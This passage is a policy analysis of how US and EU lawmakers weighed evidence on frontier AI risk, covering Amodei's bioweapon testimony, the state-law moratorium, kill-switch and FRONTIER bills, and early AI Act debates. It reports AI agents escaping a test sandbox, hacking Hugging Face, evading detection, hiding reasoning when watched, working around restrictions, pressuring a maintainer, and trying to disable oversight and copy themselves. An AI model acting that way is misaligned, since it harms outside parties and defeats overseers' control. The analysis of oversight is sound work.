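Amodei offered two kinds of support. The first was a six-month study that Anthropic had conducted with biosecurity experts. As Amodei (2023) explained in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks", and the study tested whether AI could fill in the more difficult ones. It found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". The study's question was better than that of the MIT exercise California's staff later cited, because it concerned what AI added to public sources.

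Amodei also cited the pace of progress as support. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that training methods became about twice as efficient each year. He treated the power of an AI system as roughly the product of the three. His figures give growth of 5.7 times (2 × √2 × 2) to 20 times (5 × 2 × 2) a year, or at least 32 times over two years and at most 8,000 times over three.

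The range is wide, but the larger problem is that it measures the chips and efficient methods that go into a model, and nothing in the testimony connects a given increase in them to a given number of difficult steps in biology. Amodei called his forecast a "straightforward extrapolation", but that requires at least two measurements of the same ability at different times, and he reported only one, described in words. Wiener conceded the difficulty in 2024 when he wrote that a model's performance on any single task is harder to predict than its average performance.

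Amodei gave the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. He said that government officials who had seen more found the results disquieting. He had a good reason to withhold the details, since a list of the steps that AI could fill in would help the people he was worried about. But outsiders could not check the forecast without them, so its public credibility depended on the reputation of a company whose products it concerned. Amodei did not say how many steps the experts had examined or how often the models succeeded, and no senator asked him in public.

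Amodei's forecast grew stronger as he repeated it. In writing, he had limited it to a world in which "appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", but he left this condition out of his spoken statement. Later in the hearing he said that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", although a risk can be substantial without being likely. By the end he urged senators to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

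Blumenthal had read the testimony beforehand, and in his opening remarks he said that "a number of you" had put the danger two years away. Of the three opening statements that followed, only Amodei's gave a date for biological risks. Blumenthal added that the time might be even shorter because of the number of chips, their speed and the effectiveness of algorithms. Amodei had already used these three factors to reach his estimate of two to three years, so Blumenthal counted them twice.

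He later said the witnesses all agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio corrected him, saying it could take a few years or a couple of decades. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) had reported that leading researchers, himself included, were revising estimates that had once been decades or centuries. News coverage simplified the claims further. The headline of TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) also included the claim that AI "could cause human extinction", a danger that Amodei had placed in a separate, longer-term category. The article mistakenly called Amodei a senator.

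The period Amodei named ran from July 2025 to July 2026, so his forecast can now be judged. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. In the 2026 study of novices, people with access to language models often matched experts on biology tasks done on a computer.

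Amodei was therefore largely right about knowledge, and his timing was good. The forecast that AI would fill in "all the missing pieces" is unproven, because a weapon also requires laboratory skill, which that study did not test. No AI-assisted attack has caused mass casualties, but this doesn't refute the forecast, which was about what people would be able to do without safeguards. Safeguards don't fully explain the absence of such attacks, since they did little to impede the novices in the study. The remaining possibilities are that the laboratory work is a serious obstacle or that very few people want to attempt an attack, and a legislator would need to know which.

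### The case for suspending state laws

The executives' message had changed by May 8, 2025, when Altman testified again, this time before the Senate Commerce Committee. He appeared with Microsoft's president and the heads of the chip designer AMD and the computing company CoreWeave. The witnesses urged a hands-off approach, according to Tech Policy Press, and the committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, attacked European-style rules. Fortune (2025) contrasted the hearing's focus on winning a global race with Altman's request two years earlier for a federal agency to license and audit powerful models.

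OpenAI had not become less worried about its models in the meantime, and had published its warning about biological threats only the month before. Altman's 2023 testimony had impressed senators partly because companies so rarely ask for regulation, and Durbin had called it historic. The later hearing shows that an executive's support for regulation is weak evidence about risk, since that support can fall while the company's own estimate of the danger rises.

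Within a week, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee had added a moratorium to a large budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The exceptions included one for general laws that treat AI like other technology. The House passed the budget bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it.

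The figure that supporters of the moratorium cited most often was the number of AI bills before state legislatures that year, about 1,000. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, used it to argue that companies would soon face a patchwork of conflicting rules. Under the nine classes, the figure counts as an example of other laws, though most of the bills never became law.

The number is accurate as a count of bills that mention or concern AI. Organisations that track legislation search for such bills in all 50 states and include them regardless of subject or chance of passing. By MultiState's count, only about 1% of the 2025 bills were AI safety bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that states adopted that year, which is a better guide to what companies would have to obey.

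No state had a frontier AI law in force when the House voted on the moratorium, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still before their legislatures. The moratorium would have made both unenforceable, but very few of the bills that supporters counted to justify it were frontier AI bills.

The second argument concerned compliance costs. Marcus had made an early version of it in 2023, while arguing for global rules, when he warned that companies might have to train expensive models more than once if Missouri and California had different requirements. Laws about how a model behaves could have that effect, but laws like SB 53 do not, since a company can publish a safety framework without retraining anything. The best available estimates, which Chris Painter and Will Rinehart had supplied in the state debates, also suggested modest costs for the largest developers. Small companies subject to many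 laws on hiring, lending and deepfakes had a stronger complaint, but Congress could address it without exempting frontier developers.

Competition with China was the most ambitious argument for the moratorium and the hardest to test. In July 2023 Russell had told senators that they were slightly overstating the Chinese threat, because China's developers were mostly building "copycat systems". By 2025, DeepSeek's success had made that assessment look dated. Evidence that China was catching up shows that delay would be harmful, but supporters of a moratorium also needed evidence that state laws would cause delay. No frontier law was in force, so they could only predict that effect. They could point to Europe, which had stricter rules and a weaker AI industry, but Europe's shortage of large technology companies is much older than its AI Act.

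### The case against, and the vote

Opponents of the moratorium relied mainly on incidents and existing state laws. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, listing laws on AI-generated sexual images, deepfakes meant to mislead voters, and software that sets rents. About 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, sent a letter in June, and 17 Republican governors later sent another. The letters carried more weight than most expert statements because the signatories would have had to stop enforcing or writing such laws, though they also had an obvious interest in keeping their powers.

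Child-safety advocates cited cases involving chatbots, including that of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and whose mother had sued. Such cases supported the opponents well on the narrow question before Congress, because a moratorium with no federal law to replace state laws would have removed protections against kinds of harm that had already happened. People could object to that without believing in a future catastrophe.

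Frontier risks played a smaller part in the debate. Amodei was again the most prominent person to warn of them, in the *New York Times* article that Gounardes cited in Albany. He opened with the test in which his company's model used blackmail, and argued that a ten-year moratorium was far too long for a technology that might change the world in two. He proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The test is limited evidence of danger, but his argument about time depended only on AI changing quickly, which the moratorium's supporters also believed.

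Cruz rewrote the provision for the Senate so that states enforcing AI laws would risk losing federal broadband money. Blackburn was concerned that the moratorium would block a Tennessee law protecting musicians from imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for people's voices and likenesses, but she soon withdrew her support, saying that Congress should not block state protections before passing its own. Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

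The margin of the vote to remove the moratorium overstates the strength of the evidence against it. Cruz voted for removal after the compromise collapsed, but he still wanted federal law to override state law. The vote shows that senators no longer defended that version of the moratorium. It is weak evidence of their views on frontier AI bills, because the evidence that persuaded Blackburn concerned singers and children, and her compromise with Cruz would have protected both while still suspending a law like SB 53.

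### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before releasing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress.

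Blumenthal argued that companies had rushed unsafe products to market with too little testing. Hawley said Congress should not let AI take priority over national security, civil liberties and workers. These are assertions, and the most direct support for Blumenthal's came from a hearing that Hawley had chaired 13 days earlier, where parents testified that chatbots had encouraged their children to harm themselves. Their testimony was strong evidence that companies had released products with inadequate safeguards, but it was less relevant to the dangers that the bill required the department to study, which included loss of control and hostile countries' use of AI as a weapon.

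Amodei had given the same two senators a better argument for the bill two years earlier, in 2023, when he told them that without a way to measure the risks, any system of regulation would be "a rubber stamp". A federal laboratory could run the kind of biological tests that Anthropic had described only in outline, and could show Congress the results without publishing them. The bill was also less strict than what Altman and Amodei had once proposed. Both had wanted models to pass safety tests before release, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's bill required developers to submit to testing but set no standard for passing.

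## Congress in 2026

Before 2026, members of Congress who wanted to regulate frontier AI relied mainly on forecasts, small trials of chatbots and comparisons with other technologies. In July 2026 they could also cite a serious incident. OpenAI was testing some of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents escaped the test and attacked another company. Two days after OpenAI admitted this, House members introduced two frontier AI bills.

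### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On July 16 the company announced that an intruder, probably an autonomous AI agent, had broken into its systems. OpenAI said on July 21 that the agent was its own. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' hacking skills, so its prompts encouraged them to pursue complex attacks, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

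The models were supposed to solve the test's problems inside a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, but they looked for the answers outside it. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face, which might have held the answers. They got in with a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's system run their code, then gained wider permissions and spread through its internal network. On July 28 OpenAI added that the models had broken into accounts on other services.

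METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) made the full scale of the incident clearer on August 26, after earlier accounts had described one or two agents. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

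The attack gave legislators an example that earlier debates had lacked, of frontier models harming an outside company without being told to. The harm fell far short of the mass casualties that frontier AI bills define as catastrophic, and people disagreed about what had gone wrong. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that machines going rogue was the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem. OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had weakened the safeguards that might have restrained them. But it had not asked them to attack Hugging Face, and the agents had discussed how to avoid detection. Poor containment and badly behaved models could both have contributed, so the attack could support regulating how companies run their tests as well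 as regulating the models themselves.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to use that ability. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the records needed to investigate them. The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. Fines could reach $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

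In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Lieu's office, the sponsors said the danger was "no longer theoretical." They cited the attack on Hugging Face and the government's treatment of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and said the bill addressed the problems both had caused.

That claim is doubtful in the case of the attack. OpenAI could already turn its models off, and Altman said afterwards that the company had deactivated the unreleased one. But for days nobody at OpenAI knew there was a reason to do so. The Department of Homeland Security would have known even less, so its power to order a shutdown would have been useless until Hugging Face raised the alarm. The bill's duties to report incidents and keep records fit the case better than the switch it is named after.

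The Anthropic case is better evidence for the bill, though it was a different kind of incident. In June, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The Commerce Department responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The episode shows that the government lacked a suitable legal power and had to use a clumsy one, and that Anthropic could shut down its models without a law requiring a switch.

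The release also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The poll is good evidence that the bill would be popular, but voters have no special knowledge of whether developers already have such controls. A supporter from the Future of Life Institute pointed to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Those tests concern a harder problem than the July attack, because a switch on a developer's own computers would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

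Lieu kept citing the attack through August. The opinion article *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) appeared before METR's investigators had published their count, and described a single model that "decided" to find the answer key online. A second article on Lieu's office website, *AI models are escaping their cages*, says that a person who did the same thing would be guilty of a felony. The comparison identifies a real gap, because a prosecutor cannot charge a model. However, it is a more direct argument for making the developer liable than for a shutdown requirement.

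### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as Lieu's bill, but they had written most of it before the attack. It came from a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which they had released on June 4. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and that an AI safety group said it did too little about the dangers.

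The July bill kept the part on frontier models. Every frontier developer would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model. Those that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. Those that spent at least $10 billion would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Each of the two higher tiers also has a revenue threshold. States could not impose their own new duties on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risk.

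Some bills open with findings, a list of facts that the sponsors consider established. The FRONTIER Act has none, and the text from the U.S. House of Representatives goes straight from the title to the definitions. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, opens by stating Congress's view that AI presents significant risks to national security and public safety, but the statement gives no evidence for that view.

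*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, includes statements from all six sponsors, but only Houchin offered evidence of danger. The others wrote that AI was advancing rapidly, that the window for good policy was closing, or, in Suhas Subramanyam's words, that this was "a four-alarm fire". Houchin cited the escape and dated it to "just this week", but it had happened at least a week earlier, and OpenAI had admitted it that week.

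Her example still fits her bill better than Lieu's fits his. She argued that such incidents should not be kept secret, and the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone was hurt. Like California's law, the act excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke, but that exclusion does not cover loss of control, so OpenAI would have had to report the July escape. The company would also have to report any theft of a model's weights, which California requires only if someone is hurt.

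The sponsors gave no evidence for the bill's thresholds. The Under Secretary of Commerce who would administer them could raise the 10²⁶ threshold for training compute but not lower it. The official therefore could not extend the law to smaller models if they proved dangerous, as Newsom had warned in 2024 that they might.

Congress had little formal discussion of the bill. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by early September, according to the bill's history from the U.S. House of Representatives. In June, the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill that would put the federal AI standards centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over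 the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

### Hearings before and after the attack

Congress had examined AI and hacking before the attack. On June 4, a House Homeland Security subcommittee heard from witnesses including Google's head of threat intelligence and the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Eight weeks later, the attack came up at a Senate hearing on telecommunications.

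Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised it on July 30. In *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026), a transcript that the committee's Democrats published, she called earlier attacks on telephone companies and a pipeline system "child's play" by comparison. She also said AI could give step-by-step instructions for engineering "supercharged super bugs" and could help with uranium enrichment and triggers for nuclear bombs. She cited no test or study for either claim.

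The witness, Mr Ramzanali, added a qualification that the senator had left out. He said that an attacker would still need biological materials and access to a laboratory, so the government should look at every step, including what the models could do. The 2026 study of novices had left this question open. Ramzanali proposed that biologists and nuclear weapons experts in the national laboratories test models before release.

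Cantwell and Ramzanali both opposed letting companies certify their own models. Cantwell said self-certification "certainly hasn't worked out in aviation", probably referring to the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing did much of that airliner's safety certification itself before two fatal crashes. Aviation is a good example of how self-certification can fail, but it is less helpful on what should replace it, since an AI regulator would still have few accepted standards to apply.

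| Class | Kill Switch Act release | FRONTIER Act release | Cantwell's exchange on July 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | Models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves | None | None |
| Incident | Attack on Hugging Face | Escape from a testing environment | Attack on Hugging Face; earlier attacks on telecoms and a pipeline system |
| Expert statement | A supporter's warning that models would soon help with chemical and biological weapons | None | Testimony on what a biological attack requires |
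| Expert survey or opinion poll | 86% of voters | None | None |
| Analogy | Brakes on a car | None | Aviation, nuclear non-proliferation, the international telegraph union |
| Example of another law | Export controls on Anthropic | A patchwork of state laws | None |

Neither the releases nor the speakers gave an economic figure or a forecast with a date or number. This report counts the attack as an incident, even though OpenAI disclosed it, because the members relied on the event itself.

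### Letters to OpenAI

Members used much more detailed evidence in letters to Altman than in arguing for their bills. On July 31 the leaders of the same House subcommittee, Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, asked for a briefing. In their letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), they expressed concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. They also noted that safeguards can prevent a company under attack from using a model to investigate, a drawback the bills' sponsors had not mentioned.

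On August 10, Greg Casar of Texas and 28 other House members sent a letter with 23 questions. The letter (Rep. Casar's office, 2026) cites two other cases that had become public in early August. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had twice interacted with real outside accounts without permission. In a test by the security company Irregular, models had reached the internet after being told they had no access. These cases made the Hugging Face attack more useful as evidence of a wider problem, because a single escape might have been an isolated accident.

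One of Casar's questions made good use of OpenAI's own documents. In February 2026 the company conceded that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy, a model's ability to work independently for long periods. The same month it released a model that it rated high-risk for hacking, without the safeguards against misbehaviour that its safety framework prescribed, because, it said, the model lacked long-range autonomy. That reasoning became hard to defend for newer models after agents ran a multi-day attack, and Casar's group asked what OpenAI would now do to comply. The February release also illustrates a weakness in laws like SB 53, under which developers write and interpret much of their own safety policy.

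The group asked OpenAI to publish its logs. OpenAI replied on August 31 without publishing them. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office called the reply insufficient and said it had revealed significant security errors, including improper sandboxing. That claim supports part of Khlaaf's interpretation, although Casar used it to argue for more oversight.

Blumenthal's letter of September 9 (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026) is the most technical of the group. It cites METR's finding that agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys, and a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had given the investigators data from only one week. METR had stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Both accounts can be true, because investigators can publish everything they find in incomplete data.

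Some of Blumenthal's other evidence was weaker. He wrote that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. An agent's description of itself is poor proof of who ran it, though the researchers also suggested that OpenAI had cut off access to the site by June. He cited a thread on a programmers' forum as evidence of further hijacked websites. He also cited a post on X for the claim that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was "less monitorable" and sometimes hid its reasoning when it knew that someone was watching. These sources were enough to justify questions to a company, but a committee would need the underlying documents before basing a law on these claims.

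Blumenthal also asked how often such incidents happened, which legislators had rarely done. *Time* magazine had quoted an OpenAI employee saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company, and Blumenthal requested a list of them. A complete list would have been more useful than further detail about the most famous case, because it would have shown whether escapes were becoming more common. He concluded that OpenAI's conduct showed why independent oversight should be mandatory. The evidence supports that conclusion, because Congress was depending on OpenAI to decide what outsiders could see.

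### The September warnings

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. Other researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI gave similar warnings. The same week, Hawley, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI's handling of the attack. According to CyberScoop, he wrote in his letter that he would also examine "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products".

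According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hawley told Altman that three Anthropic researchers had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. This forecast includes a probability and a time frame, so it is more specific than the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction. But it relies on three people's judgment, and nobody can test it against past cases. The survey by Katja Grace and colleagues would have been a better guide to researchers' opinions.

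Hawley's summary also omitted that Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, judged current models low-risk, even though his personal estimate was above 10%. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported both judgments, which are consistent if the danger lies in future systems. His judgment of current models weakens the case for emergency measures against them and strengthens the case for having rules ready before the next models arrive.

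On September 15 Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, which would require federal testing of frontier models. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, which said that recent attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the ability of rogue agents to damage the country's computer systems. The senators were right that agents could break into real companies, but it was less certain that agents could do damage on a national scale, since Hugging Face had itself detected and disrupted the attack.

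Hawley and Blumenthal also argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The July attack strongly supported this, because it happened during an evaluation that OpenAI ran. But simply moving testing to the government might not prevent similar incidents, because agents had also acted outside their limits in tests run by the UK institute, a government body. Hawley and Blumenthal's programme would need better containment than either organisation had managed.

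Bernie Sanders planned a closed briefing for members that month with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Cotra had examined OpenAI's records herself, so members could learn more by questioning her than by hearing another warning. But a closed session leaves no public transcript, so voters could not check what she told members or how they used it.

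### The case against legislating

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would cost the country its lead over China. A halt to American development would probably help Chinese companies. But the bills from Lieu, Obernolte and Hawley would not have halted development, so his argument applied mainly to a broader pause that Sanders was preparing to propose. Johnson offered no evidence that the reporting, audits or testing in the other bills would slow American companies enough to matter.

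President Trump called the warnings a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt it, and wrote that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. His question could support either side, because people usually give more weight to a warning that goes against the speaker's interests. His claim about China was exaggerated, because China had required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, although those rules dealt largely with political content.

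Trump added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. In August, five Democratic senators had asked how it was using that power, and by what process and standards officials decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict (Sen. Schiff's office, 2026). *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), the press release from Sen. Warner's office announcing the letter, describes the administration's standards as opaque. By September the White House had shared an outline of its voluntary testing framework with a few companies but had not published the details, so outsiders could not judge whether existing powers were adequate.

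Republicans disagreed among themselves about the danger. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana had written to the administration in June that federal testing should account for AI that improves itself without human help, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted companies to write the first rules, which Congress might later turn into law. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, pointed to the short time left before the midterm elections, which was a reason to expect no vote regardless of the evidence.

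A stronger argument for waiting would be that the attack involved models with weakened safeguards, in a test that rewarded hacking, and did limited damage. A legislator could accept every fact in METR's report and still doubt that ordinary commercial models posed a catastrophic risk. The best reply is that lawmakers can learn from near misses before a catastrophe happens, and that OpenAI had not predicted this one. The doubt is still a reasonable objection to restrictions on released models, but it is a poor objection to incident reporting, because only a fuller record of incidents could settle it.

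### The Senate Commerce Committee and the floor

Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader, were meanwhile negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk. LaCasse reports that people close to the talks told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated them. If so, an expert statement prompted the bill more than the July attack did. The resignation may explain the bill's timing better than its contents, because the bill built on legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, so outsiders could not tell which evidence had shaped it.

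OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the outcome would let the industry police itself. OpenAI's support is weak evidence for the quality of the bill, particularly as members were investigating the company at the time. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations.

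The only floor action came on September 29, when Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. He sought unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and to report urgent incidents within 72 hours. Warner said he had not spoken to any member of either party who doubted the need to act, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

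His co-sponsor Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market flotations in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Andy Kim of New Jersey cited incidents that AI companies had disclosed in recent weeks and the steps some had taken in response. Kim's incidents were evidence that something had gone wrong, and Schatz's point about incentives was a reason to think companies might not fix it unless the law required them to, but neither showed that a board in the Commerce Department was the right remedy.

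Cruz objected, which blocked the bill. He said he shared the safety concerns, but that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal law to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. He objected to Warner's remedy but did not claim that the evidence of danger was insufficient. His complaint about haste had some merit, since the bill did not yet have a number and no committee had examined it, but he chaired the committee that could have held a hearing on it.

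After a White House meeting with AI executives the same day, Johnson praised the industry's "robust internal controls". OpenAI's internal controls had failed for days in July. The White House then released a commitment, signed by Trump and the executives, that makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. It adds that turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

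### The technical reports that arrived too late

The most detailed official accounts of AI misbehaviour appeared in October, after the summer's letters and speeches and during the House's election recess, so they could not have influenced the July bills, the request for a vote or the debate on Warner's bill.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes another of the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had turned off safeguards against hacking and left internet access on, and it reported no harm. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. This is better evidence than the original incident because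 it counts against the innocent explanation that the model thought everything was simulated. Casar's group had cited the institute in August, but only on OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), covers a wider range of cases. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. A legislator can learn more about how models usually misbehave from a collection of small failures like this than from one spectacular attack. The account is also evidence that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, which had been the target of almost all the letters.

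METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on October 20, would have helped both sides. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophe from its models' misbehaviour as low in July 2026, which supports members who saw no emergency. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also considered the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out the danger. If METR is right, the reassurance will weaken as models improve, and members who relied on it would need a new assessment for each generation.

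Members of Congress could have cited evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Lieu and Moran's release, issued a month later, cites only the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as evidence of those models' hacking abilities. The restrictions show how seriously officials took the models but, unlike Epoch AI's review of an earlier model, don't measure what they could do.

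## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union adopted binding rules for the most capable AI models in 2024, before any American legislature did, but it settled the main questions in private. The rules are part of the AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in April 2021. The proposal regulated AI by its use, with a few bans, strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending, and light rules for the rest. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* points out that the proposal predated the first generative AI tools and set no specific requirements for them.

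The Commission published an impact assessment, a formal study of costs and benefits, with the proposal. It estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for checks. These estimates are for a product with one known use, so they do not show how much it would cost to regulate a model with thousands of uses. National governments and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, but neither published an equivalent assessment of it.

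### From systems to models

The Council, which represents member governments, took its position in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023). The Council agreed its text six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot's success cannot explain it. The two texts differed in what they regulated, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that Spain circulated as the Council's chair on November 28, 2023. The Council wanted rules for general-purpose systems that someone might put to a high-risk use, and would have let the Commission adjust the requirements. Parliament wanted to regulate the underlying models directly.

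ChatGPT had changed the debate by the time Parliament voted. Analysts estimated that it reached 100 million users in two months. In April 2023 a dozen members of Parliament, including the two leading work on the act, responded to the pause letter by saying they shared some of its concerns but not its more alarmist claims. They promised rules designed for foundation models. A briefing by Parliament's research service in March had focused on privacy, copyright, liability and disinformation.

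Parliament debated the act in plenary session on June 13, 2023, and March 12, 2024, and publishes verbatim records of such debates. The negotiators had settled each text before members spoke on it, and the second debate came three months after the final deal, so the records are a poor guide to what persuaded anyone.

### The case for self-regulation

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy nearly removed the new rules. Negotiators had been moving towards stricter requirements for more powerful models, and Euractiv reported that Parliament's team had suggested criteria for identifying them. The three governments then rejected this approach under pressure from their own AI companies, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The best known were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

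Italy, France and Germany made their case in a two-page paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, much as Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation", in which each developer would publish a model card describing its model's abilities, limits and safety tests. There would be no sanctions at first. They could be introduced only if developers repeatedly broke the code of conduct without correcting the problem, and after an impact assessment.

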